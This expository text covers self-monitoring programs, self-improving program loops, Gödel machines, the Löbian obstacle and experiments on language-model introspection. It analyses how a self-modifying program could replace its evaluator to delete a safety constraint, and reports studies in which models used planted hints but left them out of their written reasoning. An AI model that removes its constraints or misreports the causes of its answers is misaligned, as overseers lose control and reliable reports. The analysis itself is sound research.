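When a program monitors itself, the monitor's steps are part of the run. If the monitor tries to record all of its own steps, it falls further and further behind, like the program that simulates itself without a bound. If it leaves them out, it can keep up, but a fault in the monitor won't appear in the record.

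Sosic's director is separate, so it doesn't have to record itself, but nothing checks the director. We could add a second director to watch it, but that one would be unwatched. 3-Lisp has an interpreter above every interpreter, but this doesn't help much because the boring levels run copies of the same code. A mistake in that code would appear at every level, so none would provide an independent check.

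One reply is that a monitor can be useful without covering the whole system. For Smith, how much of the state a reflective language exposes is a design choice that depends on what its programs need. 3-Lisp exposes the environment and the continuation. As des Rivières and Smith explain, by design its interpreter does not describe how the system handles errors or stores data. A procedure such as `BOUND` needs only the environment, so it could work in a language that did not expose the continuation.

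Many computers contain an even narrower monitor called a watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down and restarts the computer if the count reaches zero. The program has to reset the count regularly, so if the program gets stuck, the resets stop and the computer restarts. The timer needs only a counter and holds no description of the program. But it can't detect a program that keeps resetting the count while producing wrong answers.

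A partial monitor also has to be protected from the faults it is supposed to detect. This is harder in a language like 3-Lisp, where user code can run inside the interpreter. If the monitor is part of that interpreter, user code that can repair the program can also disable the monitor. Two separate monitors could check each other as well as the program, like the several inspecting parts in the NASA chapter. Each could detect some of the other's failures, but if both rely on the same mistaken requirement, neither will report the mistake.

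## A program that simulates itself in order to improve itself

A 3-Lisp program can change its own state while it runs, and Sosic's director can change the program it monitors, but neither has a built-in test of whether a change is an improvement. In a July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues add such a test to Cutland's totally introspective program. Their program simulates the start of its own run, scores the result and outputs a modified version of its code. They propose it as a model of what an AI system would need in order to keep improving itself without human help.

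### The loop

On each run, the program does the following:

1. It recovers its own code, e, from a stored description, as a quine does.
2. It simulates program e for at most T steps and records the trace.
3. An evaluator, V, turns the trace into a verdict, such as a score.
4. A modifier, M, uses the verdict and e to produce the code of a successor, which the program outputs.

The successor then runs in the same way, which gives a series of programs S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on.

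Suppose S₀ begins by looking for a factor of 8,633, trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. It finds 89 on the 88th attempt. M also simulates a version that skips the even numbers after 2, as the preprint allows. The new version finds 89 on its 45th attempt, so M outputs this version as S₁.

Without the limit T, the simulation would never end, so the program would never score or output anything. But the limit also restricts what V can measure. If T leaves time for only 40 attempts, both versions are still searching when the simulation stops, and V gives no reason to prefer either. A version that tried 89 first would beat both on this test, but for most other numbers it would only waste an attempt.

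As with Cutland's program, the trace ends while S₀ is still simulating, so it leaves out the most important part of the run. V can therefore evaluate how S₀ searches for factors, but not how S₀ scores and edits programs.

### "Behaves as" and "outputs"

Zhang and colleagues derive their program from Rogers's form of the recursion theorem. Let g(e) be the code that M produces from program e. By Rogers's form, some program ω behaves the same way as g(ω). But the loop instead requires a program that *outputs* the text g(ω).

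Rogers's form gives almost the opposite of what they want. It guarantees a program ω whose behaviour M's edit leaves unchanged. In the earlier example of an edit that adds 1 to a program's output, the only fixed points were programs that never halt. Similarly, if M is meant to improve what programs compute, its fixed points are the programs it fails to improve.

The mistake is easy to repair by applying Kleene's form to g(e, x) = g(e), which gives a program that outputs its own modified code on every input. The preprint's formal definition of the loop also requires the program to output its successor, so the mistake does not invalidate the loop.

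### Which programs can the loop reach?

The preprint's completeness theorem states that any program of this kind can turn itself into any other program, through a finite series of self-modifications.

To prove it, Zhang and colleagues give the program a fixed layout: a body and a description of that body. The body contains a kernel that recovers the code and runs the simulation, a block of settings that specifies M, V and T, and some free space. Each edit changes the body and then regenerates the description to match. This avoids the fault in our Python quine, which lost a comment because we had added it in only one of the two places.

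The program can replace even its kernel, in three steps. The first writes a new kernel into the free space, the second sets the successor to start there, and the third overwrites the old kernel, which is no longer running.

So edits can change every part of the body. But whether a given program will ever make those edits depends on its M. Consider this variation on the Python quine:

```
p, q = 1, 1
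s = 'p, q = %d, %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (p*p + 2*q*q, 2*p*q, s))'
print(s % (p*p + 2*q*q, 2*p*q, s))
```

It prints the same program with 3, 2 in the first line instead of 1, 1. That program prints one with 17, 12, which prints one with 577, 408. The fractions 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408 are better and better approximations to the square root of 2. We could rewrite this program in the preprint's layout and add a simulation whose result has no effect on what M does. It would then meet the definition of a self-improving program, but it would never turn into `print('hello')`.

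The theorem is false as stated. The preprint defines each step by the M and V that the program already stores, so each program has exactly one successor. No starting program reaches every text, because a text without the required layout ends the series. For example, `print('hello')` and `print('goodbye')` both lack that layout, so no series can reach both.

The proof fails because it switches to a different M. It uses one M that runs through every possible content of the free space, then another that outputs the desired text, but nothing makes the starting program install either of them. The proof does show that for every text, some program in this layout outputs it, and that an outside editor who could choose a new M at each step could reach any text. It doesn't show that the program will make those changes to itself.

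### Does self-modification need a stored self-description?

The preprint's necessity theorem concerns programs that can write anything into any region of their own code while leaving the rest unchanged. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a program must store a description of its body and a part that decodes the description.

A program that outputs an edited version of itself must be able to output its entire code, since the edit might change nothing. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as a proper part, so the program has to generate the code from a stored description.

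This conclusion depends heavily on two assumptions. The program must be *self-contained*, so nothing outside it can supply its code. This excludes the script `cat $0`, the symbol `*` that Jones and his colleagues added to their language, and 3-Lisp. Its modifications must also be *directed*, so it must compute each edit itself. This excludes random mutations and outside editors. The preprint states both assumptions openly, but they rule out most of the alternatives to a stored description before the proof begins.

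The proof also assumes that a program modifies itself by outputting a complete new text. On an ordinary computer, a program can overwrite one cell of memory and leave the others alone. An edit that changes nothing then requires no output, so it doesn't show that the program can produce its code. Laing's machine raises another difficulty, because it starts without a description of itself and gets one by inspecting its parts. The theorem excludes it only if inspecting one's own parts counts as outside help.

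Even where the theorem holds, it covers only a program's code. The proof never requires the program to simulate its own run or evaluate anything, although the preprint concludes that the program must have the full layout, including the simulator. The theorem also does not apply to programs that modify only part of themselves, such as a chess program that adjusts a few numbers after each game.

### A machine that waits for proof

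Another theorem in the preprint is that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program meets a given standard of performance. This is Rice's theorem, applied to standards that depend only on what a program computes. The theorem does not cover the change from S₀ to S₁ in our example, because both versions find the same factor and differ only in speed. It also does not rule out a program that correctly judges a limited class of edits.

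One way to deal with this limit is for a program to make only the changes it can prove beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a machine that does this. The Gödel machine starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial software and rewards, along with whatever its designers know about its environment. The axioms can include the machine's own software for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

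The searcher looks for a rewriting program together with a proof of a statement of this form:

*Running the rewriting program at time t will bring more expected reward than continuing as before.*

When the machine finds a valid proof before time t, it waits until t and then runs the rewriting program. This program can replace all the software, including the proof searcher, but not the memory reserved for hardware such as the clock.

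In Schmidhuber's example, a machine controls an agent whose fridge is empty at eight in the evening, and the shops close at half past eight. The machine may be able to prove that changing its plans and leaving now is better than staying at home to work out the best route.

Proofs can also use facts about the machine's current state. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof, marked with the time. It must reject any part that would change while being read, such as the number of the next instruction. The machine may still be able to work out that number from its code, as a totally introspective program does.

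Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal", in the sense that it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. This is because the machine compares the rewrite with continuing as before, which includes adopting any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. The new program may still not be the best possible one, because the current searcher might never find the best.

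The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which isn't enough. Suppose one axiom is that the shops close at nine, when they actually close earlier. This axiom could be consistent with all the others, and the machine might use it to prove that it has time to plan the route. Its agent would then find the shops closed and go hungry. For the theorem to hold, the machine's axioms must lead only to true conclusions about its rewards.

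Finding a proof can also take an extremely long time. The initial searcher runs proof-generating programs and divides its time among them according to probabilities fixed in advance. If the program that produces the right proof has a probability of one in a million, the search takes roughly a million times as long as running that program alone. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but it first has to prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

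Zhang and colleagues show how to turn their loop into a Gödel machine by having V check whether the trace contains a valid proof of the required kind. M searches for proofs and carries out the rewrite when V accepts one. Zhang and colleagues prove that this loop and the corresponding Gödel machine make the same rewrites in the same order.

The loop is therefore general enough to include Gödel machines. But M and V are now the Gödel machine's own parts, so we can infer little from the equivalence about loops with other parts, such as the one that looked for factors.

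The equivalence also ignores running time, although the Gödel machine's rewards can depend on it. The loop has to simulate the Gödel machine's software step by step. If the simulation is ten times slower, a proof that takes the Gödel machine ten minutes takes the loop an hour and forty minutes, which may be too late to earn the reward. The preprint's claim that the loop inherits the Gödel machine's optimality is therefore doubtful whenever time matters.

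### Trusting a successor

A machine that relies on proofs has a further problem if its successor also relies on them. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They find that the most straightforward design runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

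Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, explain the obstacle with an agent that has a safe default action. It does something else only if it has a proof, in some theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. Suppose it considers building a successor that works in the same way. It would like to reason as follows:

1. My successor will take the default action unless T proves that another action is at least as good.
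2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So my successor's action will be at least as good as the default.

An outside observer who trusts T can accept this argument. But the agent has to carry it out within T, and by Löb's theorem, a consistent T cannot prove line 2 in general. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does, even an exact copy of itself. Adding line 2 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent.

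The obstacle can also protect an agent from a bad argument. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. If it trusts its later self, it can argue: "If I wait, I will later either press the button or find a proof that it will get pressed anyway. In both cases it gets pressed, so I can wait." It can repeat this argument at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't prove its later self trustworthy can't use the argument, so it presses the button now.

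One partial solution is to make each successor's theory weaker. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let each later theory add the assumption that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop.

Fallenstein's better solution uses an infinite series of true theories, each of which proves that certain statements are true if the next theory proves them. These statements concern conditions that a program can check at any time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, but only for goals that it can express in this form.

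The obstacle affects Gödel machines too, since they can't prove in general that a successor using the same theory is reliable. Fallenstein and Soares add that such a machine has trouble comparing a rewrite with carrying on as before. It can't prove that its theory is consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so the machine might later, by luck, "prove" that it should switch to the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that the present rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

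This argument has exceptions. Schmidhuber mentions an environment in which the machine gets the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. If every delay reduces its reward, the machine can prove that starting now is better than waiting, whatever it might prove later.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the obstacle by having the program test its successor instead of proving it reliable. The program simulates the successor for T steps and checks its behaviour. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the simulation does not require assuming that the successor's reasoning is correct. However, the test does not guarantee how the successor will behave after step T.

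Testing also leads to a descent like the one from T₇ to T₀. To check how a successor edits itself, the program has to simulate the successor's entire loop, including the successor's simulation of the next program. If each simulated step takes ten steps to run, the successor's step limit can be at most about a tenth of the program's. A limit of 1,000,000 steps falls to 100,000, then 10,000, then 1,000, and soon becomes too small to assemble the code. If each successor keeps the same limit, the series can continue, but no program in it tests its successor's entire loop.

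The preprint also can't combine this reply with its optimality theorem, because the reply applies to the version of the loop that tests, while the theorem applies to the version that waits for proofs, which faces the Löbian obstacle.

Another approach uses probabilities instead of proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that one earlier probabilistic system still suffered from the procrastination paradox.

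### Constraints in the code

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if a designer writes a safety constraint into a self-improving program, nothing inside the program can guarantee that the constraint will survive. Some series of modifications would delete it. The evaluator could reject those modifications, but another series could first replace the evaluator. They infer that a guaranteed constraint has to be outside the program, where the program cannot change it.

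This corollary relies on the completeness theorem, so it fails in the same cases. The program that approximates the square root of 2 never changes its last line. If the hardware works correctly, every successor has the same last line, so a constraint written there would also survive.

The layout does not protect any part of the body, so whether a constraint survives depends on M and on every later M that replaces it. No general method can determine whether it will survive. Suppose M keeps a counter n and, at stage n, runs some other program for n steps. If that program halts within those steps, M deletes the constraint. Otherwise, M adds 1 to n. The constraint then survives exactly when the other program never halts, so a method that settled all such cases would solve the halting problem.

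It is therefore useful to store a constraint where the program can't write to it, because nobody then has to analyse every possible M. Under the corollary, this protection can come from hardware, other software or an institution. Elsewhere the preprint argues that human and institutional oversight is currently the only such protection and a "structural necessity". There may be good reasons for human oversight, but the corollary doesn't show that it is necessary, since read-only memory would also meet the corollary's requirement.

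### The introspection threshold

Von Neumann thought machines below a certain "critical size" could build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it could build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest self-improvement has a similar threshold. They conjecture that, in their formal model, a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with the introspective design described above. They do not claim that this design guarantees better performance, and they propose no measure of how close a system is to the threshold.

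The conjecture is nearly true by definition within the model, because only programs with this design can take part in a series of self-modifications. Outside the model, the three-line program above is a counterexample. It contains a description of itself but no simulator or evaluator, and if there is no limit on the size of its numbers, every successor has a better approximation than the last.

The conjecture is more interesting if it concerns programs that get better at improving themselves. Our three-line program doesn't do this, because its rule for finding the next fraction never changes. But none of the preprint's theorems shows that a program has to simulate itself to improve the way it improves. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point to language models whose attempts to correct their own answers stop helping after a few rounds. These models differ from the formal loop in many ways,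 so their failures don't show that a lack of self-simulation is the cause.

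## Language models that report on themselves

The self-modelling programs in the previous sections work because someone designed them to. A programmer makes a quine's string match its code, and Smith built access to the continuation into 3-Lisp. Nobody designs a large language model this way. Engineers write a fairly short program that mostly multiplies and adds, but training sets the billions of numbers it multiplies by, called the model's *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of a text.

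The model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it runs a *forward pass*, in which the text goes through a fixed series of layers. Each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called *activations*. The last layer gives every possible token a probability. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass.

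In our earlier terms, a language model's code is the engineers' program together with the weights, and its input is the text. A configuration consists of the text so far, the activations and the number of the next layer.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program can run a language model and print its own code, weights included. We could write one by storing the weights as data in a quine. But the surrounding program would do the printing, and the model's layers would still not receive the weights as input. The theorem also gives us no reason to expect that training will give the layers access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that their introspective program doesn't show that current models contain anything similar.

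### What a model would need

To report on its own run as Cutland's program does, a model would need a description of its weights, a way to execute that description, and enough steps to do so.

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, has about 32 billion weights and 64 layers. After each layer, it holds 5,120 numbers for each token of the text, so an uncompressed copy of the weights would fill the numbers held after one layer for more than six million tokens. The model also cannot read its weights. They act on the activations as P's instructions act on its registers, and P has no instruction that copies its own instructions into a register. Zhang and colleagues add that the description needn't be a literal copy of every weight. It could be shorter if the model could recover the rest, as the Python quine recovers 40 characters from 20.

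The model would then have to apply the description to a text, as a universal program applies a program's code to an input. If simulating one layer takes at least one real layer, a model with 64 layers can't simulate all 64 layers of its own pass and still have a layer left to report the result.

Zhang and colleagues say that current models fall short of their introspection threshold, possibly because the models have incomplete access to themselves, pass information through their layers in only one direction, and have limited depth. They call what these models do "quasi-introspection".

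### One pass or many

A pass has the same number of layers however long the text is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, assuming that the number of digits in each activation grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. They proved that a circuit of fixed depth, whose gates only check whether enough of their inputs are on, can compute anything that such a transformer computes in a single pass. Such a circuit can do many steps in parallel, but it is bad at long chains of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

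An ordinary computer can easily run any given program for n steps, where n is the length of the text. A single pass can't do this for texts of every length unless every problem solvable in polynomial time can also be solved with a logarithmic amount of memory, which most complexity theorists doubt. For self-simulation, this means that a pass probably can't do what our bounded universal program does in general, although it may handle short cases or use shortcuts.

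The limit changes if the model can write other tokens before its answer. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so the text serves as memory, like a Turing machine's tape. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with polynomially many extra tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Like Kleene's theorem, this is an existence result. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

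Generating extra tokens gives a language model more steps of computation but no description of its own weights. If someone pasted that description into the prompt, the model could read it as Case's robot reads its own program in a mirror.

### Networks that output their own weights

In 2018 Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson trained a network to output its own weights, and called it a *Neural Network Quine*. The network receives the position of one weight and outputs that weight's value, so we can read out the whole network one weight at a time. A network with several layers can't have one output for each of its weights, because every output needs at least one weight of its own and the earlier layers need some too. A fixed random transformation turns the positions into inputs. The network doesn't have to reproduce this transformation, just as the Python quine doesn't print the interpreter.

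A network's copy of itself can be nearly right, whereas a quine is either right or wrong. Chang and Lipson reduced the error by alternating ordinary training with "regeneration", in which they replaced the weights with the network's own outputs. Like the empty program, a network whose weights are all zero is a trivial solution, because it outputs zero for every weight and so copies itself perfectly.

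When Chang and Lipson also trained a self-copying network to recognise handwritten digits, the two tasks competed, and the network got better at recognising digits but worse at copying itself. Thomas Gabor and colleagues later showed, in *Self-Replication in Neural Networks* (2019), that ordinary training methods can produce networks that make non-trivial copies of themselves. All these networks can output their weights because researchers trained them to, but predicting text doesn't require that ability.

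### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model without access to its weights might still be able to predict how it tends to answer. It has *privileged access* to a fact about itself if it can determine the fact more reliably, or with less computation, than an outside observer with the same evidence. Researchers usually test for this by training a model and a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour, then comparing how well each predicts that behaviour in new cases. If the first model predicts better, it may be using information that the examples don't contain.

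*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test of this kind with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. One version of each model learned to judge claims about its own behaviour, and another learned to judge claims about the other model's. Training improved their judgements considerably, but neither model judged claims about itself better than the other model did.

The test comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which reported the opposite result. The paper asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, it asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were told to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model continues with "Fuji" when given that prompt, the correct answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would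 favour wealth. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

Before training, GPT-4o answered 32.6 per cent of such questions correctly, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained the models on 30,000 examples and tested them on new kinds of prompts.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
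|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so capability doesn't explain why Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More examples didn't close the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. The predictions had partly changed with the behaviour, as Smith's causal connection requires of a self-description.

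Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the answer, "Fuji", and later layers picking out its second letter. The model doesn't need a copy of its weights for this, because the weights are already running. Jones and his colleagues used a similar shortcut when they let the existing interpreter run a program directly. But the model has to work out both the answer and the letter in one pass, which would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story.

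One objection is that training may only have taught the models to ignore the words "suppose someone asked you". The question then becomes "What is the second letter of the mountain's name?", which a model can answer by picking a mountain, without predicting its own behaviour. It would still beat the other model, because it tends to pick the same mountain under both wordings.

I don't think this refutes the result, because Binder and colleagues define introspection by where the information comes from. The model has information about its own behaviour that the other model couldn't get from the examples. But the objection makes the result less impressive, since the model gets this information by doing what it would have done anyway. It also suggests that the advantage should disappear when a model can't easily rehearse the behaviour. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer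 under pressure from a user 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time.

Another difficulty is that the two models may work differently. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) dealt with this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including nearly identical models. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences like "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, they compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English.

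If a model has privileged access to its own grammar, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. For 294 pairs on which the models had disagreed, each model's answers fitted the probabilities of these nearly identical models about as well as its own. The fit was significantly worse only with the probabilities of unrelated models.

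These models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did badly without it, so the two results are compatible. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which presents a set of tests called Introspect-Bench, makes the strongest claim on the other side. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they respond, and that this ability arises in ordinary training.

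### Changing the activations

Researchers can also change a model's activations directly and ask the model about the change. This resembles changing a digit in a register halfway through a run. A totally introspective program would miss the change, but a language model might detect it, because its later layers take the changed activations as input.

In the newest experiment of this kind, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences. They added the same list of numbers to the model's activations at every word of one sentence, without changing the text, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. They also trained a *probe*, a simple external classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the last token.

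| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would give 11.1 per cent. Early in training, then, the model's activations contained the answer, but its reply didn't use it. Carlson's machine was similar in that it held its own code in a register but never listed the statement that identified it. The comparison between probe and model isn't quite fair, however, since the probe learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none.

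The probe also did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights, reaching 37.2 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels. A change to the activations is therefore easy to detect, and a model can detect it without any general ability to inspect itself. The result also depends on the set-up. When Rubin and colleagues changed the activations after layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

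In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) set a harder task. To get a representation of bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the bread representation to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

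A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the injected word. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text, for example from repeated mentions of bread. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models falsely reported one.

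Lindsey also checked whether the injections just make a model say yes, and found that they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions where the right answer was no. Some failures were odd, such as when the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When they asked about it, the model replied that the word was an accident. If they had also added the pattern representing "bread" to the model's activations before that point, it tended to reply that the word was intended. The reply depended on the model's earlier activations as well as on the text, so the model was using information from its past run, which Cutland's program never does.

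### Detecting that something is wrong

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeats the injection experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers, but its rate of correct names was at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Of the wrong names it gave, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If the model had some access to the injected concept, we would expect its mistakes to be related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then makes up what it is.

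They also found that an injection could make Qwen accept strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. It reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted either claim, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

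The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama-3.3-70B a document that explained introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while similar information helped a smaller Qwen model.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models detect the injection itself or just an unusual situation. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and put an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" in the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

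This is the best criticism of the injection experiments because it explains the same answers more simply. It doesn't show that the models lack access to their activations, since answers that can also be triggered in other ways may still depend on those activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looks for the cause inside Gemma3-27B. A group of features in the layers after the injection responds to the disturbance and suppresses other features, called gates, that otherwise make the model answer no. Different concepts activate different features in the first group, but these act on a common set of gates. The model uses largely separate mechanisms in later layers to name the concept, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

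The experiments also show that the ability comes from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, began to tell the two cases apart when it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma detected 63.8 per cent of injections instead of 10.8 per cent, and its false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

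Locating a change, as Rubin's base model did, requires less than detecting one, which these base models couldn't do. Rubin's question assumes that there is a change, so the model only has to find the sentence that stands out. To say whether there is a change at all, a model also needs a standard for how much disturbance is normal.

### What should count as introspection?

Researchers disagree about these results partly because they judge them by different standards. The easiest standard to meet is accuracy. A correct report about a model's reliability helps us decide whether to trust its answer, wherever the report comes from. But a report can be accurate without the system having examined itself. The 24-character Python program reports its length correctly because a programmer counted the characters, and a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because it was trained to.

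In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that correctly infers its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. They consider this a minimal case of introspection. The temperature affects the text, and the model works out the temperature from the text, so the temperature itself causes the report. People sometimes learn about themselves this way too, as in the E. M. Forster line that opens the paper, "How do I know what I think until I see what I say?"

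In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply that anyone else could read the same text. They found that models were no better at inferring their own temperature than at inferring other models' temperatures. They therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the intuition behind this requirement with the example that you know you are hungry without having to watch yourself eat.

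The requirement matters because a system's report on itself adds nothing if an outsider can find out as much for the same effort. Tests can easily miss this. In some earlier experiments, models had learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted the labels just as well from only the words of the input, before the model had processed them.

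But whether access is privileged depends on what we give the outsider. Someone who has the code of Cutland's totally introspective program can compute its trace as reliably as the program can, and with as little computation, so by this standard the program doesn't introspect. Rubin's probe, which had access to the model's activations, found the altered sentence more often than the model did. A model can therefore have privileged access compared with its users but not with researchers who can read its activations.

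A third standard is causal grounding, which requires the report to change when the state changes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the best case for it in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, which is one number in one layer. On new text, the reports were close to the real values. But when the researchers replaced the value of a late-layer neuron during the run, the reports mostly did not change unless the value came from the last token. The models had learned to guess the value from other clues that usually go with it.

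Such a report is accurate in normal conditions and fails when something unusual happens inside the model, which is when we most want to rely on it. Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the models to report replaced values. The new reports followed the replacements and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill didn't carry over to neurons that the models hadn't trained on, so they had learned to read only particular parts of themselves.

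Singh and colleagues require more than grounding and privileged access. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The report would be accurate and grounded, but nothing in the system would represent the activations as its own state. They compare this missing self-representation to reflection in programming languages. Lindsey has a similar requirement, which he calls metacognitive representation, and says his experiments give only indirect evidence for it.

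The circuit in Gemma is more complicated than a single threshold on one quantity, because two opposite changes to the activations can both trigger it. But it still isn't a description in 3-Lisp's sense, where a program receives its continuation as data and can do anything with it. I doubt that yes-or-no answers could show whether a model has such a description, since a good enough detector would give the same answers.

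The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes the results as mixed.

### Why written reasoning is not a trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often call this text a reasoning trace. The text leaves out almost everything in the model's configurations, so it isn't a trace in our sense. For each token it processes, OLMo 3 32B computes 5,120 numbers after each of its 64 layers, or 327,680 in total, but only one token appears in the text.

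The model couldn't catch up by writing more. If it wrote one activation per token, each token would need another pass with 327,680 new activations. The report would fall behind like the program that simulates itself without a bound, but much faster.

A language model's written reasoning can be part of its calculation as well as a report on it, because the model reads the text again at every pass. The text is the only route from the last layer back to the first, so if a problem needs a longer chain of steps than one pass allows, some intermediate results have to go through the text. But the model could also reach its answer within the layers and write down reasons that had nothing to do with it, because nothing in the way it produces text prevents this.

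*Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. As a record of the run, the text therefore usually left out one of the causes of the answer.

Someone who has the weights can still recover a real trace from the text. A run depends only on the weights, the prompt and the random choices of tokens, and the text records all of those choices. Running the prompt and the text through the layers again therefore recovers every activation. On real hardware, the recovered activations can differ slightly from the originals. When Rubin and colleagues repeated some of their runs, the activations didn't always match the saved ones within the margin they had set, and the results depended on which software performed one of the operations in each layer.
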